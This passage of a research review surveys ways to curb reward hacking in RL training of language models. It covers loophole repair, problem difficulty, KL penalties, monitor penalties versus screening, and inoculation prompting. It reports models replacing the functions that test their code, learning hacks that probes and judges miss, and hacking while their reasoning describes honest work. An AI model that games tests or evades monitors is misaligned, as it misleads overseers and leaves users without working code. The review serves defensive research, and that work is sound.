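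Finding every loophole is much harder. Deng and colleagues point out that repairs get harder as environments become more complex, and they cite reports of exploits appearing faster than developers could filter or fix them. If the gap between scores on the training tests and on a hidden test suite grows after a repair, the system has probably found another loophole.

A team can also help honest solutions compete with hacks by choosing problems that the model can sometimes solve. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on LeetCode problems with the loophole that Deng and colleagues used, which lets the model replace the function that tests its code. They compared three sets of problems, which the model solved 20%, 38% and 49% of the time before training. All ten runs on the hardest set learned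 to hack, but only six of ten did on the easiest. If difficulty made no difference, there would be about a 4% chance that all four clean runs among these 20 came from the easiest set.

Hacking also began about 70 steps later on the easiest set. To check whether easier problems had only delayed hacking, Wong and colleagues extended those runs from 400 to 800 steps and found almost no change. The models trained on easier problems also did better on the hard test problems, by 4 percentage points on average. Giving partial credit for passing some of the tests was less useful, since it delayed hacking only slightly, and that delay could have been due to chance.

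Problems can also be too easy, since a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem when every rollout succeeds. A reasonable rule is to leave out problems that the model never solves in a fair number of attempts, then bring them back as it improves. The order of problems matters too. Deng and colleagues used their simulator to choose orders that roughly doubled the time before hacking took over.

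If hacking starts anyway, the team can stop the run and return to an earlier checkpoint. Deng and colleagues define onset as the point when half of all rollouts contain hacking, which is useful for comparing runs but much too late for stopping one. The alarm should go off at the lowest hacking rate that the detector can reliably distinguish from its false-positive rate. Returning to a checkpoint loses any honest skill the model has gained since then, and restarting without fixing the cause recreates the conditions that led to the hacking. If hacking returns sooner after each restart, the checkpoint probably isn't early enough.

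### How a KL penalty caps a hack

A KL penalty doesn't remove a loophole, but it can limit how common the hack becomes. Wang and colleagues give the standard objective, which in the notation used here is to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) )

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, r is the reward, π is the policy and π_ref is the reference model. Consider a prompt with only two possible behaviours, a hack that earns 1 and an honest attempt that fails and earns 0. If the hack's probability is p₀ in the reference model and p in the trained one, the objective becomes

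p − β [ p log(p/p₀) + (1 − p) log( (1 − p)/(1 − p₀) ) ]

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives

log-odds(p) = log-odds(p₀) + 1/β

The same formula applies when a correct solution competes with failed attempts. The table shows where each would settle if training reached the exact optimum.

| β | Hack that starts at 0.2% | Correct solution that starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 40% |
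| 0.5 | 1.5% | 65% |
| 0.3 | 5% | 88% |
| 0.2 | 23% | 97% |
| 0.1 | 98% | Over 99.9% |

In this example, a β of about 0.3 limits the hack while leaving most of the room for honest learning, but lowering it to 0.2 more than quadruples the hack's share. The right value also scales with the reward, so if a success earns 3 instead of 1, β has to be three times as large to have the same effect. GRPO changes the scale again by dividing by the spread of the rewards.

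The penalties researchers use are often far too weak to set such a cap. Wong and colleagues used a β of 0.001, and the main experiments by Golechha and colleagues went up to 0.02. Even at a β of 0.02, a reward of 1 would add 50 to a hack's log-odds, enough to make almost any hack dominant, so it isn't surprising that their models learned to hack at most settings.

The penalty also treats honest and gamed successes alike. If both earn a reward of 1, the optimal policy multiplies their probabilities under the reference model by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same for any β. On a prompt that the reference model solves 20% of the time and games 0.2% of the time, gaming would account for about 1% of successes. If the model games another prompt just as often but solves it only once in 10,000 attempts, gaming would account for about 95%. This is another reason to remove problems that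 the model almost never solves, especially since a hack learned on hard prompts can carry over to easy ones.

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked no better than stopping training early. The penalty also can't stop a model from exploiting heavy-tailed errors in the reward. It may make gaming harder to see, since Golechha and colleagues found models trained with a penalty that hacked while their reasoning described honest work. If the KL divergence has levelled off but the hack rate keeps rising, the penalty is too weak.

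### Penalties and screening compared

If a loophole stays open, the team can use a monitor to flag individual rollouts. A penalty subtracts points from flagged rollouts, while screening leaves them out of the update. In *Steering RL Training* (December 2025), Wong and colleagues compared the two methods, again using Qwen3-4B and LeetCode problems. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of responses.

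The researchers ran each condition three times for 200 steps, then measured hacking with the loophole open and task performance with it closed. One set of monitors used exact labels, which they could compute because they had the real tests. Another used a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, and a third used a language model as a judge.

| Condition | Hacking after training | Task performance |
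|---|---|---|
| Loophole closed | About 0% | Baseline |
| Loophole open, no intervention | 79% | Correct answers declined late in some runs |
| Exact labels, penalty | About 0% | Above baseline |
| Exact labels, screening | 0.9% | Above baseline |
| Probe, penalty | 0% | Better than with the judge |
| Probe, screening | One run of three learned to hack | Better than with the judge |
| Judge, penalty | Reduced, despite low accuracy | Clearly worse than with the probe |
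| Judge, screening | Two runs of three learned to hack | Clearly worse than with the probe |

Penalties prevented hacking more reliably, but screening hurt task performance less. At the same monitor accuracy, models trained with screening solved about 2.3 percentage points more of the test problems. A penalty applies to the whole response, so a false alarm discourages good code along with whatever triggered the alarm.

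Screening can fail for a different reason, which is that its definition of a hack may be too narrow. When Wong and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with 400 steps, hacking broke out in four of ten screened runs even though the labels were exact. Their definition excluded correct solutions that also replaced the test function, so those responses stayed in the training data and earned full reward. The model was never penalised for replacing the function and kept learning to do it. The monitor should therefore flag tampering whether or not the solution is correct.

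The first benchmark showed little sign of this problem. If 40% of runs go wrong, there is about a 22% chance that three runs will all go right.

### How large a penalty has to be

Monitor accuracy determines the smallest penalty that makes hacking unprofitable. Suppose passing the tests earns c points and each flag costs λ. The monitor flags a share t of hacks and a share f of honest attempts, and honest attempts succeed with probability q. A hack earns c − tλ on average, and an honest attempt earns qc − fλ. Hacking therefore pays less only if

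λ > c(1 − q) / (t − f)

In the first benchmark, c and λ were both 3. The labels were right 90% of the time, so t was 0.9 and f was 0.1. With these values, the penalty was large enough only if honest attempts succeeded more than 20% of the time. The untrained model solved about 20% of the training problems, so the penalty had no margin on average and was too small on the harder problems. In one of the three runs, the model learned to hack. *Steering RL Training* suggests a penalty of 4 for this case, which would be enough even if every honest attempt failed.

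The formula assumes that the monitor's error rates stay the same, but they changed in the 2026 experiments. Wong and colleagues used a judge and a probe trained on other kinds of deception, and in most runs the model learned to hack despite the penalties by producing hacks that the monitors missed. Simulated monitors that were right only 70% or 90% of the time did at least as well as these monitors, because their errors were random, which left the model no pattern to exploit.

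A judge's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of how well it would work. Four judges did about equally well beforehand, but training with the most capable one, GLM 5.1, produced a model that solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% when Qwen3 235B was the judge. Three judges that weren't used in the Qwen3 runs also lost 30 to 34 points of accuracy on the hacks from those runs, so a second judge isn't necessarily an independent check. In another run, the model never hacked, yet the probe's detection rate on known hacks fell from 89% to 48%. A team should retest its monitor on a fixed set of known hacks during training, even when the hack rate is zero.

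Larger penalties can also cause problems. When Wong and colleagues doubled the weight of a penalty proportional to the probe's score, 40% of runs degenerated into responses that avoided the penalty by making no real attempt at the task. Weak penalties also failed. *HACKTRACE* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a different monitor, which it used to train Qwen3-8B. With a penalty weight of 1, cheating was at 0.0% late in training and honest passes were at 21.3%, compared with 50.9% and 12.5% under a rival penalty based on self-reports. With a weight of 0.5, the new monitor did worse than the self-report penalty.

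Wong and colleagues then applied these findings together in two new environments, using easier problems, more sensitive monitors, and either a stronger judge with penalties or a probe with screening. In one environment, a medical assistant earned partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. The improved judge reduced this kind of hacking by 23.2 percentage points compared with no monitor, without affecting task performance. The improved probe reduced it by 22.4 points but lowered performance by 1.2 points.

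In the other environment, the model could earn more reward by filling biographies with invented details. The improved judge lowered hacking by 86.2 points, while the probe lowered it by only 9. Even with the judge, only 32% of the claims in the biographies were correct, compared with 49% when the reward favoured detail less, so fixing the reward worked better than monitoring its effects.

### Permitting the exploit

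The remedies so far are meant to keep hacking rare. With inoculation prompting, the trainer assumes the model will hack during training and tries to change what it learns from doing so. The trainer adds an instruction saying the exploit is acceptable in this case, then removes the instruction after training.

There are two main reasons to expect this to work. The first is that the model may learn to hack only when it has permission. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes the method as moving the triggers for bad behaviour outside the situations the model normally encounters. The second is that a model that hacks against its instructions may take on the character of one that ignores what people want. Giving permission should reduce this risk, because the model is still doing as it was told when it hacks.

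If the first explanation is right, hacking itself should become rare once the instruction is gone. If only the second is right, the model may keep hacking but shouldn't start to lie or sabotage research.

The evidence is stronger for the second prediction. Yudelson and Ivanov list three mitigations that worked in MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiments at Anthropic: preventing the hacking, varied safety training with human feedback, and inoculation prompting. According to Jose and Stastny, inoculation prompting was the most reliable of the three at preventing broader misalignment. Safety training depends on which tasks it covers. In the Anthropic experiments, feedback on conversations left misalignment in place on programming tasks. A team that relies on safety training should include the kinds of task where the model learned to hack, and should treat a gap between chat and task results as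 a sign that the training has failed.

Jose and Stastny repeated the test on Llama 3.3 70B, with five runs in each condition. Their models still learned to hack, but those trained with permission to do so scored about the same on misalignment as models that never hacked. One of the prompts worked unreliably on models that had first read documents praising reward hacking, even though the prompt and the documents agreed. This suggests that the wording and the model's earlier training both matter.

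Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from the method in their reproduction. A reader commented on their post that a prompt asking the model to hack produced the highest average misalignment, and the person who replied agreed that the low rates and wide error bars make this hard to interpret. Misalignment was inconsistent in those models to begin with, so the method had little to prevent, and the lack of benefit counts only weakly against it.

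*Steering RL Training* tested the first prediction and measured hacking after removing the prompt. Some runs rarely hacked, while others had learned the behaviour almost completely. The most protective prompt explained the loophole in detail, but it also reduced task performance the most. So inoculation doesn't reliably stop a model from gaming its tests, though it may stop the gaming from changing the model's behaviour elsewhere.

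Inoculation may also leave problems that ordinary tests miss. An instruction that permits hacking is an obvious candidate for the kind of hidden trigger that *Conditional misalignment* warns about, and a user who writes "just make the tests pass" may come close to reproducing it. An auditor should test an inoculated model with no instruction, with the original instruction, and with ordinary requests that resemble it, and should record hacking and broader misalignment separately.

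### Forbidding the exploit

Telling the model not to hack has little effect when hacking consistently earns more reward, even though it seems the more natural countermeasure. Models hacked despite such instructions in experiments by Golechha and colleagues and by Yudelson and Ivanov. About 50 steps after Yudelson and Ivanov added the instruction, their model hacked slightly more on one held-out test and otherwise behaved as before.

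Strict warnings made broader misalignment much worse in MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiments but not in Yudelson and Ivanov's, perhaps because the latter added their prohibition late. When a prohibition is present from the start, every rewarded hack is an act of disobedience. The models also differed, so only an experiment that varies the timing while keeping the model fixed could settle the question. Prime Intellect's tests with the word "silver" suggest that small models may not respond to the meaning of such instructions.

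Prohibiting specification gaming therefore seems a poor remedy during training unless a monitor or a repair enforces the prohibition. This doesn't apply to instructions given after training, because the model is then no longer rewarded for ignoring them.

### Prevent every hack, or limit what hacks teach?

Some of these remedies conflict, so a team may have to decide which to favour. A prompt that permits an exploit can make hacking appear sooner, and penalising the model for doing what the prompt allows gives it contradictory training.

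If prevention works, the model never hacks and so has no bad lesson to generalise. Prevention also protects the skill that the run was meant to teach, whereas an inoculated model may spend most of its training practising shortcuts. People who use a coding assistant want working code, and a model that fakes its tests does not meet that need even if it is honest in conversation.

Those who would rather limit what models learn from hacks can reply that prevention is never complete. Developers can't find every loophole in a large collection of environments, and a monitor will miss some hacks. Training against a monitor can also select for hacks that are harder to detect. If some hacking is inevitable, it is safer for the model to treat it as permitted than as successful disobedience.

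The choice depends largely on how many loopholes are likely to remain. For a small environment with a known flaw, prevention is clearly better, because the repair takes little work and hidden tests can confirm that it worked. For a large and varied collection, prevention alone looks too optimistic, so it seems reasonable to repair the flaws the team can find and use inoculation in environments where it suspects others. Yudelson and Ivanov's models showed that spread isn't inevitable, so a team should measure it before making large sacrifices to prevent it.

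### A decision table

| Problem | Remedy | Best evidence | Main cost | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise distorts the policy | Reduce noise well before the end | Exact results on small grids | Less exploration | A copy trained with low noise does better |
| Noise must stay high in training only | Learn off-policy | Cliff walking | Ignores real disturbances | Good scores only without disturbances |
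| Known loophole | Repair the environment | Patched environments in Jose and Stastny | Engineering time | Hidden tests and training tests diverge |
| Honest attempts rarely succeed | Use more solvable problems | Ten runs per condition in Wong and colleagues | Fewer hard problems | Groups with no honest success |
| Hacking has begun | Stop and return to a checkpoint | Relapse under a restored flaw | Lost training | Earlier onset after each restart |
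| Rare hack grows quickly | Strong KL penalty | Mostly theory | Slower honest learning | KL steady, hack rate rising |
| Loophole can't be closed | Penalty, or screening with a sensitive monitor | Both of Wong and colleagues' benchmarks | False alarms, learned evasion | Monitor misses known hacks |
| Hacking may spread | Inoculation prompting | Jose and Stastny, five runs per condition | Hacking remains | Misbehaviour under similar prompts |
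| Hacking has already spread | Varied safety training | MacDiarmid and colleagues | Broad task coverage needed | Good chat results, bad task results |

### A worked choice

Suppose a team plans a coding run of 400 steps with 256 rollouts per step. Passing the tests earns 3 points, and the untrained model replaces the test function in 0.2% of its responses. The chance that this happens at least once in the first ten steps is over 99%, so the team can't count on the loophole staying undiscovered. The full run would include about 205 examples even if training never reinforced the behavior.

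The team should first repair the grader, for example by running the real tests in a separate process that the model's code can't alter. It should then run its saved hacks through the new grader, which should reject all of them except those with correct solutions. Next, it should sample new responses to look for other exploits. If 3,000 responses contain none, the combined rate of other exploits is probably below 0.1%. That still allows for about 100 examples during the run, so the team should keep monitoring.

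It should also set aside problems that the model never solves in 16 attempts, and bring them back later. A stronger KL penalty is less attractive. With a reward of 3, a β of 0.9 would keep a hack that starts at 0.2% from rising above about 5%, but it would also limit a correct solution that starts at 1% to about 22%.

If the team can't change the grader, it should penalise every replacement of the test function, even when the solution is correct. A simple check of the code may catch nearly all of them. If the team has to rely on a judge like the one in Gabor and colleagues' study, with a detection rate of 82% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the penalty must exceed 3.7 points to deter hacking on problems that the model can't solve. A penalty of 4 would be enough, as long as the judge's detection rate doesn't fall.

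With a reliable check for replaced test functions, the team could stop the run if they appear in more than 1% of rollouts over five steps, or at least 13 of 1,280. At the original rate of 0.2%, the team would expect two or three, so chance alone would almost never stop the run.

Before relying on the setup, the team should repeat the run with different random seeds. If the true failure rate were 40%, six runs would all be clean only about 5% of the time. Runs of this size took Wong and colleagues 8 to 12 GPU-hours each on Nvidia's H200 chips, so six would take roughly 50 to 70 GPU-hours. If the model learns to hack in any run, someone should read that run's rollouts before changing the penalty, because the model may have found a loophole the team doesn't know about.
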